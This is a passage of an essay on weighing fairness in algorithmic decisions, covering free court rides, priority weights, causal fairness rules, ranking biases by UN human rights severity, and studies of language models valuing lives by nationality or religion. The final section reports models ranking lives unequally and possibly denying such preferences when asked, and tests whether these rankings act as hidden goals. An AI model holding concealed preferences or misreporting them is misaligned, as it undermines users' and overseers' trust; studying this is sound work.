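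Medical bodies have made different decisions about using race or ethnicity to predict cardiovascular risk. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* reports that the American Heart Association has dropped race from its risk calculation in favour of factors such as kidney disease and social deprivation, while Singapore's guidelines still use ethnicity. Both decisions could be right, because the benefit of including race or ethnicity depends on what other data the model can use and how patients react.

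### Free rides to court

When money is limited, helping one group more means helping another less. American judges often order the arrest of people who miss a court date, which can lead to weeks in jail. Some people miss court because they can't get there. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) examines how a public defender's office could distribute free rides, using records of 22,283 cases from Santa Clara County, California.

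The efficient method is to offer rides to the clients whose chance of appearing in court would rise most per dollar. With a budget of about $80,000, it would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse and the researchers assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile.

Instead of requiring equal spending, the researchers give inequality a price. In one simulation, they score each policy as follows:

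score = expected appearances per client − λ × (sum of the groups' gaps from average spending)

With λ set at 0.004, a gap of $1 for one group counts as much as losing four appearances per 1,000 clients. At that setting, the policy learned by one method spent $2.21 less per Vietnamese client than the overall average of $5, compared with $3.36 less when λ was zero. The penalty reduced the gap but didn't close it, because at that weight the remaining inequality was worth accepting for the appearances gained.

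Full equality between groups may reduce the total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 white and 5,000 Black defendants, in which the Black defendants lived farther from the courthouse on average. Spending $10,000 on rides to court produced at most 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black defendants. Giving them half the rides reduced the total to 710, a loss of less than 3%.

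The researchers then described such a city to 144 Americans. Only 19% chose the policy that would produce the most court appearances. The most popular choice was an even split of rides, and many wanted to give Black residents more than half. Most respondents were therefore not simply maximising total appearances, at least when the loss in appearances was this size. But they were answering an online poll about an imaginary place, and people who face jail for missing a court date might choose differently.

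The calculation depends on the simulations' assumption that everyone who gets a ride turns up. *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failure to Appear in Criminal Court* found little evidence that free public transport reduced missed court dates in Seattle. That randomised trial could rule out a reduction of more than six percentage points, but not a smaller one. A transit card is also less convenient than a car to the door, so car rides might have a larger effect.

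Other options may also be better than any way of dividing up the rides. In a trial with 5,709 clients in Santa Clara County, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues (2023) found that automated text reminders cut the share jailed over missed court dates from 6.2% to 4.8%. A reminder costs the same wherever the client lives. *Learning to Be Fair* suggests that persuading judges to issue fewer arrest warrants might work even better. A developer who only compares a biased ride program with an unbiased one could miss both alternatives.

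### How much more should a benefit to one group count?

A smaller example shows when it makes sense to accept fewer court appearances. A public defender has $2,000 to spend on rides to court. In group A, whose members live near the courthouse, a ride costs $10 and adds 0.10 expected appearances, or one extra appearance per ten rides on average. In group B, a ride costs $40 and adds 0.16 expected appearances. Each group has more people who need a ride than the budget could cover.

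| Policy | Rides for A | Rides for B | Extra appearances | Total if B counts 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 200 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All to B | 0 | 50 | 8 | 24 |
| Equal spending | 100 | 25 | 14 | 22 |
| Equal numbers of rides | 40 | 40 | 10.4 | 23.2 |

Although a ride adds more appearances in group B, a dollar spent on group A adds 0.010 appearances, compared with 0.004 in group B. A program that maximises appearances will therefore spend nothing on group B. Correcting this by spending equally on both groups would result in six fewer appearances, and giving both groups the same number of rides would result in 9.6 fewer.

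The office might still think that group B should come first because its members are worse off. It can express this as a priority weight, a number that makes a benefit count for more when it goes to someone worse off. With a weight of w on group B's appearances, B comes first if

0.004 × w > 0.010, or w > 2.5

At 2.5, all four policies are equally good. Below that, the whole budget should go to A, and above it, the whole budget should go to B. Neither equal policy is ever better than both extremes, because each extra dollar always does more weighted good in the same group. The office needs another reason to share the money. For example, the gains may shrink once the people who most need rides have them, or the gap itself may be bad, as the penalty in *Learning to Be Fair* assumes.

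The weight given to group B should not count the same advantage twice. Suppose police stop people in group B more often, so a missed court date leads to twice as many days in jail for them. Even a utilitarian who gives no one priority would then value a court appearance in group B twice as much, and the weight needed to put B first falls to 1.25.

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished this kind of calculation from giving priority to the worse off. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) defined the priority view as the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) put rough numbers on an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a family with a healthy child and a disabled child must choose where to live.

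| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would choose the city if they count a unit of well-being more than five times as much for the disabled child. The numbers measure well-being, not money, so this extra weight is separate from the fact that a dollar helps a poor person more.

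Giving priority to the worse off is also different from valuing equality. If equality is good in itself, then bringing the healthy child down to the disabled child's level would be better in one respect, even though it would help no one. Parfit considered this fatal to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Someone who holds that view can reply that the change is still worse overall. The distinction matters for fairness measures because a developer can often equalise error rates by making a program worse for the group it serves best, which is purely a loss on the priority view.

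Economists have a family of formulas that covers the range between these positions. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one called the generalised Gini welfare function, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives more weight to those who are worse off. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Nagel's family should choose the suburb, by 12.2 to 12, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it should choose the city, by 11 to 10.6. Equal weights give the same ranking as the total, while putting all the weight on the worst-off person leaves everyone else out of the calculation.

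All these views apply most naturally to individuals. If the office knows who has no car or has recently lost a job, it should therefore put the weight on those facts instead of on membership in group B. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that American law may also forbid the office from using race.

### Who may set the weight

Rosenfeld and Xu leave the weights to a "social planner", who may be a real official or an imaginary figure representing society's preferences. This simplifies the mathematics, but in practice a real person has to choose the weights. If the public defender's office buys its program from a company, the company's engineers may already have chosen a weight of 1 without thinking of it as a choice. In the example, changing the weight from 2.4 to 2.6 would move the entire budget from one group to the other.

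For a public service, whoever is accountable for the budget, such as a county board, should set the weight. The board should publish it in terms that a voter or a defendant can understand and object to, such as "we will give up as many as three appearances in group A to gain one in group B" rather than "group B has a weight of 3." Polls can inform the decision, though Chohlas-Wood and colleagues admit that it is hard to identify whose preferences should count. The office's clients have the most at stake but are a small minority of voters, so their preferences could easily have little effect on a countywide poll.

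The board's choice also has limits. A majority vote would not justify counting a minority's appearances at half the value of everyone else's, just as it would not justify pricing insurance by skin colour. Most consequentialists would also reject such a weight, because they require an impartial scale that gives no one arbitrary priority. A priority weight meets this requirement only if it is based on how badly off people are and would move to another group if circumstances changed.

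### Fairness rules that leave everyone worse off

In the ride example, each policy has something to be said for it, because helping one group more means helping the other less. Some fairness rules don't even offer that exchange. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, examined definitions based on what would have happened if a decision, or a person's race, had been different. They illustrate them with college admissions:

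- Counterfactual equalised odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each racial group, and likewise among those who would not graduate.
- Counterfactual fairness: an applicant's chance of admission would be the same if the applicant's race, and everything it affects, had been different.
- Path-specific fairness: the same requirement, but only for certain routes of influence, such as race affecting test scores through schooling.

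For almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies any of these definitions is provably worse than some other feasible policy, as judged by every decision-maker in a broad class. These decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group but may disagree about how much diversity is worth. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternative policies produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

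If a policy can't be changed in a way that all these decision-makers would prefer, it sets a cut-off for how promising applicants from each group must be and admits everyone above it. Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who wouldn't. Filling the available places and equalising the first rate determines the cut-offs, so the second rate will be equal only by coincidence. Otherwise, the college can satisfy equalised odds only by rejecting some applicants in favour of less promising ones from the same group.

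Counterfactual fairness can be even stricter. Suppose that any applicant, had they been of a different race, could have had any other test score. The rule requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people they might have been. The applicant with the highest chance can match that average only if all those people have the same chance. Everyone's chance must therefore be equal, so the college has to hold a lottery.

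A hypothetical college with 500 places shows how ignoring applicants' strength can reduce both the number of graduates and the number of disadvantaged students admitted. Strong applicants have an 80% chance of graduating, and weaker ones have a 40% chance. The majority group has 400 applicants of each kind, while the disadvantaged group has 50 strong applicants and 150 weaker ones. A lottery for the 500 places would, on average, admit 100 disadvantaged students and produce 290 graduates. If the college instead admitted 390 strong applicants from the majority group, and all 50 strong applicants and 60 weaker ones from the disadvantaged group, it would have 110 disadvantaged students and an average of 376 graduates.

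The proof is a serious problem for anyone who adopts these definitions to help disadvantaged applicants. But it covers fewer decision-makers than the researchers' phrase "every stakeholder" suggests. It leaves out a weak applicant who would have had an even chance in the lottery, and anyone who thinks the college should ignore race whatever the results. It also doesn't cover every causal definition. One definition requires that, among rejected applicants, equal shares of each group would have graduated if admitted. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy this requirement, though not in the college simulation.

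### Objections to counting only outcomes

Suppose a court's risk program wrongly keeps a few innocent members of a small minority in jail, and many other residents feel slightly safer as a result. With enough residents, their small gains would add up to more than the prisoners' losses. Giving extra weight to the prisoners' losses only raises the number of residents needed to outweigh them. Most people would say that the prisoners have a right to be free, however large the residents' total gain.

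Card and Smith discuss a similar case, in which a doctor kills one patient to save five, and reply that such a policy would look much worse once we count all its consequences. This is probably true of the jail as well, since people would come to fear the courts. But this argument makes the prisoners' freedom depend on how other people react. A better answer is to give up the first premise and treat rights as limits, so that we compare outcomes only among policies that violate no one's rights. This rules out many policies for detention but few for free rides, because no one has a right to a particular ride.

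Some people hold that unequal treatment is wrong in itself, even when it violates no other right and everyone benefits. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably defend race-blind medicine in this way, but want its defenders to acknowledge its drawbacks, particularly for Asian patients. The principle is more convincing when following it costs $1.50 per person than when a clinic is rationing treatment. Anyone who accepts it in the first case but not the second is weighing the wrong of unequal treatment against its results.

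Uncertainty makes any calculation of outcomes less reliable. If a ride in group A adds 0.04 appearances instead of 0.10, a dollar does the same good in both groups, and any priority weight above 1 puts B first. The data may also record the wrong outcome. In the diabetes study, a model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk for everyone, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. Such a model could look accurate and still miss the people who most need a test.

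Card and Smith reply that we are rarely in total ignorance, and that trying to help people usually does more good than trying to harm them. That is true, but experiments are more helpful for choosing between two well-meant policies. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared an ordinary randomised trial with adaptive ones, which gradually shift rides towards the people who seem to benefit. The two best adaptive methods did more good during the experiment and produced better policies for later use. Card and Smith are sceptical of using such methods for complex social problems, where conditions change and participants can suffer. Their objection is strong for loans that people may be unable to repay but weak for free rides.

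Effects that build up over time are harder to test. The program can cause them, as in the feedback loop of predictive policing, or when a lending program changes who has the savings to qualify for the next loan. Card and Smith's fuller formula multiplies outcomes by a discount factor γ for each year of delay. Suppose that giving all the rides to group B also builds trust in the courts, which adds four appearances every year afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the later gains are worth 36 appearances today, so B's total is 44, compared with A's 20. With γ at 0.5, they are worth only four, so B's total falls to 12, below A's 20.

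Card and Smith see no obvious moral reason to give future people less weight, but they want strong evidence before a policy burdens people now for a possible future gain. In this example, that means checking whether trust rises before relying on 36 appearances that nobody has observed yet.

Even a consequentialist may do better by following rules than by calculating the consequences in each case. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020) explains that the theory can judge rules and institutions, as well as individual acts, by their consequences. Simple rules save effort, let people know what to expect and are harder to bend. If a company may use race whenever it expects good results, it will be tempted to predict good results whenever using race is profitable. A general ban on using race could therefore do more good than case-by-case judgement, even though it gives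 the wrong answer in some cases.

This is a good consequentialist argument for equal treatment as a default, and it is especially strong for AI, because anyone who installs a program is in effect choosing a rule that will treat thousands of similar cases the same way. But the argument also supports exceptions, as long as they are rules too. A hospital could forbid its models to use race unless the expected gain to patients exceeds a published minimum. Depending on the minimum, the hospital might allow models to use race in deciding who gets scarce heart treatment but not in routine diabetes screening.

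## Deciding which biases to correct first

A hospital with a published minimum can decide how to handle race one model at a time. But a company that builds such models and tests them in several languages and for several groups can find more biases than its staff can fix before release. It then has to choose which to fix first. If nobody makes that choice openly, the company may start with the biases that are easiest to measure or most likely to reach the newspapers.

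The order also matters because correcting one bias can make another worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four debiasing methods on ten small open models. In each of 160 experiments, they targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions, and then measured the effect on all four. Their score combines a model's coherence, meaning how often it prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one, with its balance between stereotyped sentences and their opposites:

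score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s)/50

Here s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an s of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72.

The score for the targeted kind of stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three kinds became significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks. For example, methods aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.7 points on average and the profession score by 3.2.

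A lower score doesn't always mean more bias. If coherence in the example fell from 90 to 80 while s stayed at 60, the score would drop to 64 even though the model's answers were no more stereotyped. The largest models tested had only about 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones tended to lose more coherence, so today's leading models may lose less. But the risk is real enough to affect priorities. A fix for a trivial bias isn't worth making if it worsens a serious one, so a developer has to decide first which biases are serious.

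### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles

The treaty rules on special measures help decide whether a preference is permissible, but not which of several problems to tackle first. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights include a rule for setting that order. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles for governments and companies in 2011. They aren't binding law, but they apply to companies of every size. Under principle 24, a company that can't deal with all its harms to human rights at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited.

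Severity has three parts:

- Scale: how grave the harm is.
- Scope: how many people it affects or will affect.
- Irremediability: how far it is impossible to restore people to a position at least as good as the one they were in before.

*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), the official guide to the UN's principles on business and human rights, explains that money counts as a remedy only if it can restore what people lost. A bank that wrongly refused someone a loan might reconsider and pay the extra interest, but no payment reverses a death. Delay can also make a harm harder to repair. The guide's example is unfairly dismissed workers who move away for other jobs before their employer offers to take them back.

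Risk here means risk to people, not to the company. An offensive picture that spreads online may damage a company's reputation more than bad advice to people whom journalists rarely interview, but that doesn't make the picture a higher priority. The company should still address lower-priority harms after the more urgent ones, and it should consult the people affected and consider whether delay would hurt vulnerable groups more than others.

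The rule ranks harms but not rights, because human rights law has no hierarchy in which one right, such as free speech, always comes before another, such as health. It also gives no way to weigh the three parts of severity against each other. A harm can be severe because of one part alone, so a minor harm to ten million people and a single death could both qualify. A company that has to choose between them must make its own moral judgement.

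The United Nations guide is not entirely clear about how much likelihood should count. According to the guide, severity should be the dominant factor, and a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm less priority, but probability can affect the order in some circumstances. *Guidance on National Action Plans on Business and Human Rights* (2017), which is for governments, adds another criterion, leverage, meaning the power to change a situation. Developers could use it too, because a company can retrain its own model but may only be able to persuade a bank to use the model differently. But leverage would be a poor reason to fix only the easy biases, because under the Guiding Principles a company that causes a harm itself should stop it.

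### Testing models for human rights risks

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns these criteria into tests of what models write. An evaluator picks a task in which a model's output could affect people's rights, designs measurements for that task, and interprets the results for each right. The measurements cover scale and scope, as well as likelihood, which Raman and colleagues added from the practice of human rights consultants. They judge remediability at the end, because it depends on how an organisation uses the model, for example on whether an editor checks the output.

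The researchers tried the method on headlines about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. They had five models write new headlines for reports from 14 news outlets, using 12 versions of the prompt. They checked whether each headline stated that the claim was false, implied that it was false, or did neither.

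| | Stated | Implied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 53.3% | 28.2% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% |

Claude corrected the claim most often, but 72.8% of its uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity, the highest share of the five models. Raman and colleagues treat this as a greater risk to Haitians. However, Claude failed to correct the claim in only 13.8% of its headlines, so uncorrected headlines that mentioned ethnicity made up about 10% of its total. For GPT-4o, 51.9% of uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity. Its failure rate was between Claude's and LLaMA's, so such headlines made up 7% to 13% of its total. GPT-4o may therefore have produced them either more or less often than Claude.

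The researchers then rated the risk to two rights:

| Right | Scale | Scope | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Medium | High | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | High | Medium | High |

They considered remedies limited for both, because many people see only the headline and never a correction.

The likelihood ratings are hard to reconcile with the results. The researchers rate the risk to freedom of thought as "high" and the risk of leaving a false claim uncorrected as "medium". Yet the models significantly strengthened the original headline's political slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%, while they left a false claim uncorrected in 18.5% of headlines. The "high" rating may be because all five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did, which the researchers also count as a risk to freedom of thought. Even so, another team could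 reverse the two ratings based on the same figures.

The measurements are rough as well. The automatic labels matched the human ones about 79% of the time, and the researchers list one headline as failing to correct the claim, though it was about a mayor elsewhere in Ohio managing a growing Haitian population. Raman and colleagues accept that other fields would need different measurements. Their method is most useful for working out what a serious failure looks like in one product. It doesn't compare failures across products, which a developer with a long list needs to do.

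Finding a possible human rights violation is easier than weighing it against others, so a model that detects violations well may still be poor at deciding which to correct first. *UDHRBench* (2026) includes an automated judge that checks outputs against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Measured against experts' labels, the judge has an F1 score of 89.8%, which combines the share of problems it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

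*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily eleven models accept a government restricting a right, for instance to protect public safety. It uses 144 scenarios in English and seven other languages. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to health and education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. Most also accepted limits more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. On a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

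Machine translation may explain part of the gap between languages, although the researchers checked the translations and found that they mostly kept the original meaning. A company that let such a model set its priorities could rank bad medical advice too low, and might get a different ranking if it asked in another language.

### What the Sustainable Development Goals can add

The Sustainable Development Goals start from what people lack, rather than from the harm a company does, as the Guiding Principles do. In 2015 the UN's member states adopted 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030, on matters such as poverty, health, education and gender equality. They pledged to leave no one behind and to try to reach "the furthest behind first".

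The states named groups that need particular attention, including children, disabled people, indigenous peoples, refugees and migrants. They also named needs, such as health care for everyone and wider access to banking. If a developer's chatbot gives poor medical information to a remote indigenous community and poor restaurant tips to tourists, fixing the medical information first clearly fits the goals better.

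The goals are much less helpful when they conflict, because the states declared them indivisible and didn't rank them. A larger model might give better medical advice but use more electricity, helping one goal and hindering another. *Good AI for Good* (Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum, 2022) cites an earlier study in which experts judged that AI could help achieve 134 of the targets and hinder 59. Since there are only 169 targets, at least 24 must be on both lists. The pledge to reach the furthest behind first doesn't settle such conflicts either, since one group may have the worst health care and another the worst schools.

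Theodorou and colleagues also searched eight national AI strategies and two international guidelines for words related to the goals, and found none of their terms for gender equality. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the terms included "suffragette" and "suffragist", which few AI strategies would use. The researchers also acknowledge that a search finds only the words one thinks of. They argue that the goals at least offer common measures of progress, unlike vague principles such as fairness. The goals do offer such measures for poverty and child mortality, but none of their targets measures bias in a chatbot.

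In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It calls on companies as well as governments to minimise discriminatory outcomes and to consider the needs of different language groups, disabled people, women and girls, and others at a disadvantage. It also says a human should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, which is close to the Guiding Principles' concern with irremediable harm. But UNESCO accepted that the recommendation's values can conflict and left those conflicts to be assessed case by case, within the limits of proportionality and human rights.

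*Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), by a panel of 40 experts, says that AI still lacks strong performance across languages. It also says that many AI harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, and that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. These findings are a good reason to test medical advice in less widely used languages early, though the panel doesn't report how many of the health conversations are in those languages. The panel doesn't set priorities itself because it has no mandate to prescribe policy.

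At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that any future agreement must prioritise safety, especially for children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Following his view would make biases in children's products a higher priority to correct, but it is one official's view, and states have not agreed to it.

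Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, praises the panel's finding that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, not individual outputs. If so, a developer should rank biases separately for each use of a model, instead of once for the model as a whole. A tendency to mistranslate numbers, for instance, is a nuisance in recipes but dangerous in instructions for taking medicine.

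### Ranking three invented biases

Suppose a company finds three biases before it releases its products. The cases and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

- Medical advice: a clinic's chatbot misses more signs of serious illness in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for models to learn from. A nurse will check its answers before patients see them, so serious harm is unlikely.
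- Credit scores: people in one region get lower scores than people elsewhere with the same repayment records. Bank staff can override the scores but often won't.
- Story characters: a story generator usually makes members of one ethnic group servants or thieves.

The company gives each bias a severity score out of 100, based on scale, scope and irremediability. It also estimates the chance that a harm of this severity will occur within a year.

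| Bias | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Rank if likelihood multiplies | Rank if likelihood only breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Credit scores | 40 | 60% | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Story characters | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 2 | 3 |

The medical bias ranks last under one rule and first under the other. Multiplying gives the expected harm, which most consequentialists would want to reduce. But it requires severity scores that are proportional to how bad the harms are, so that the medical harm really is 2.25 times as bad as the harm from the credit scores. If the company gave a preventable death a score of 1,000, the medical bias would have an expected harm of 50 and rank first under both rules.

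Multiplying also depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood, which is probably least reliable for the medical bias. The company may have few testers who speak the language, and a busy nurse may approve answers without reading them closely. The medical bias would rank above the stories if its likelihood were about 11%, and above the credit scores if it were about 27%. A company that has hardly tested its chatbot in a language could easily be wrong by that much, and a lack of complaints wouldn't be reassuring if speakers have no easy way to complain.

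Using likelihood only to break ties avoids this problem but creates others. It would put the medical bias first even if the chance of harm were one in a million, while people in the disadvantaged region kept losing loans. The result also depends on how finely the company grades severity. If the company used only "high", "medium" and "low" and graded both biases as high, they would tie and the credit bias would come first.

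In this example, the medical bias should come first. A 5% chance of a death is not remote, a death cannot be reversed, and the UN guide rejects low probability alone as a reason for delay. For remote dangers, the company needs to publish a likelihood below which correction can wait, even if the possible harm is grave.

The company can work on other biases while it corrects the first one. It could switch off medical advice in that language within a day, then correct the credit scores while it spends months collecting better medical data. Switching off the advice also harms the language's speakers, particularly if they have few doctors, so it should be temporary. And if the stories take only an afternoon to fix, it would be silly to leave them for a year because they are third on the list.

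The severity scores can also change with how a system is used. If schools adopted the story generator as a reading app for ten million children, its scope would be much larger, and the company might reasonably correct the bias in the stories before the bias in the credit scores.

### Human rights as a shared standard

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) defend human rights as a basis for such decisions. They observe that most research on AI fairness comes from Western institutions, while companies sell the products worldwide, so researchers may impose local values without realising it. They consider human rights a better starting point because the idea has some support in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought, and because movements from indigenous campaigns to the Arab Spring have claimed these rights as their own. Human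 rights also assign responsibilities to companies as well as governments, and provide a vocabulary that engineers can share with the people their products affect.

The best argument for using human rights to set priorities is that they direct attention to who is harmed and how. A survey of 146 papers on bias in language processing found little discussion of why the biases were harmful, or to whom. A developer who knows only the size of a statistical gap can't tell whether it matters more than another gap of the same size.

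One objection is that agreement among states doesn't prove a rule is morally right. Governments once treated the slave trade and colonial conquest as lawful, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that the Declaration's drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, India and Lebanon, and that a larger group of countries shaped the human rights treaties of 1966. They rely on an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral beliefs support the same rules for their own reasons.

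That is a good reason for a global company to start with human rights, since it needs a standard it can justify to users who disagree about much else. But a widely acceptable standard can still be mistaken or incomplete. The declaration's list of grounds for discrimination doesn't name disability or sexual orientation, and covers them only if "other status" is interpreted to include them. A company that checked only for bias on the named grounds could miss both.

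Critics also say that cultures interpret rights differently, and that Western governments have used the language of rights to serve their own interests. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that governments have done this, but reply that anti-colonial movements used the same language against Western powers. Interpretations can differ even within a small research project. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), people checking chatbot answers for violations of the Universal Declaration disagreed about answers that expressed reluctance to live next to drug addicts or former fighters. Some saw a violation and others a personal preference. Such disputes would make it hard to place the story characters in the ranking. They are much less of a problem for the medical bias, because hardly anyone thinks that speakers of a minority language deserve worse advice about a serious illness.

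Another criticism, which Prabhakaran and colleagues associate with Marxist scholars and the historian Samuel Moyn, is that human rights neglect collective goods and the distribution of wealth. An investment assistant that works best for rich clients might widen inequality without violating anyone's rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. This gap is partly filled by the Sustainable Development Goals, which include reducing inequality.

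They reply similarly to the objection that human rights leave out animals, agreeing that other things matter too, but they don't show how to include animals in a ranking. The Guiding Principles' process for assessing harm doesn't even mention the environment explicitly. UNDP (2023), the UN's development programme, includes it in draft guidance through the human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which UN member states recognised in 2022. Under that approach, animals count only as part of an environment that people have a right to. If a veterinary chatbot gave worse advice about injured hens than about injured dogs, the bias might never appear on the company's list, however many hens suffered as a result.

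## Judging models that rank lives and causes unequally

A company that ranks harms by severity normally assumes that a death counts the same whoever dies. Language models sometimes give answers that contradict this assumption. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as saving people from different countries, and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

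The way a model ranks lives and causes changes with the task it is doing, and there can be good reasons to help people in some countries first. An unequal ranking may therefore not be a bias to simply remove, even if it looks like one.

### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues gave a model two outcomes, A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and asked it in both orders, because models sometimes choose by letter. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked A regardless of which option was labeled A. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, so the researchers interpret the repeated A as indifference. Averaging over both orders turns those answers into an even split.

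They then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, chosen to fit the model's answers as closely as possible:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. If the two variances add up to 1 and x's average utility is 1 higher, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

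Finally, they fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, a is how strongly that number affects the utility, and b is the utility of saving one person. In an invented example, a is 1 for both of two countries, while b is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one person from the first country then has a utility of 2.3. Saving N people from the second has a utility of ln(N), which reaches 2.3 when N ≈ 10, so the exchange rate is about ten people from the second country to one from the first.

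Small differences in utility change this rate a lot. If the gap were 1.6 instead of 2.3, the rate would be five to one. If the gap stayed at 2.3 but a were 0.5 for both countries, it would be a hundred to one. The rate comes from fitted curves, so it may not match what the model would choose if offered exactly ten Americans or one Japanese person.

GPT-4o's utilities were much lower for lives in the United States than for lives in China, and lower for lives in China than for lives in Pakistan. In a test on religion, about ten Christians counted as much as one atheist. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the same model directly about such preferences may produce a denial that it has them.

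Critics have objected that the question doesn't say that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. News of a recovery in a country with few hospitals might suggest that health care there is improving, and a model could prefer that news without valuing the patient's life more. This is a serious objection to treating the rates as measures of how much a model values different lives. But the rankings aren't just noise, because they stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, relabelled the options or put pages of software code before the questions.

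### Newer models and other groups

The blogger Arctotherium (2025) repeated the exchange-rate experiment with newer models and other categories. According to Pirate Wires, which published the results, most models valued the lives of men, white people and American immigration officers less than those of other groups. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was egalitarian. The tests used the same method as the original, so the objection to the question applies to them too.

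Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. In every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes for countries were saving 60 people from places such as Kenya, Bangladesh or Yemen. The three lowest were saving one person, most often from Russia or Saudi Arabia. Because the number of people saved also differs, these lists don't show how the utilities for saving one Kenyan and one Russian compare.

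Poverty explains only part of the pattern. Kimi K2.5, one of the models, ranked North Korea last. The models may be reproducing disapproval of certain governments, which would be a bad reason to rank the people they govern lower.

The results for religion are less clear than some summaries suggest. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that the models rated atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. In the paper's examples, six of the seven models ranked saving one Christian among their three lowest outcomes. But DeepSeek ranked saving 1,000 Christians first, and Qwen3.5 9B ranked saving one atheist last.

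Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether these rankings act as goals. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other models judged the texts without knowing what was at stake. The text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to try hard, its text won 76.8% of the time. This is good evidence against a hidden drive to save some nationalities before others, at least in these models, though a model can give unequal advice without such a drive.

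### The same model in different contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether the rankings hold when a model is working on a task. Five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The outcomes ranged from receiving a dollar to nuclear war, and included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven regions.

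The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. A high correlation is to be expected, because a model is likely to rank nuclear war below a gift of money in any context. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

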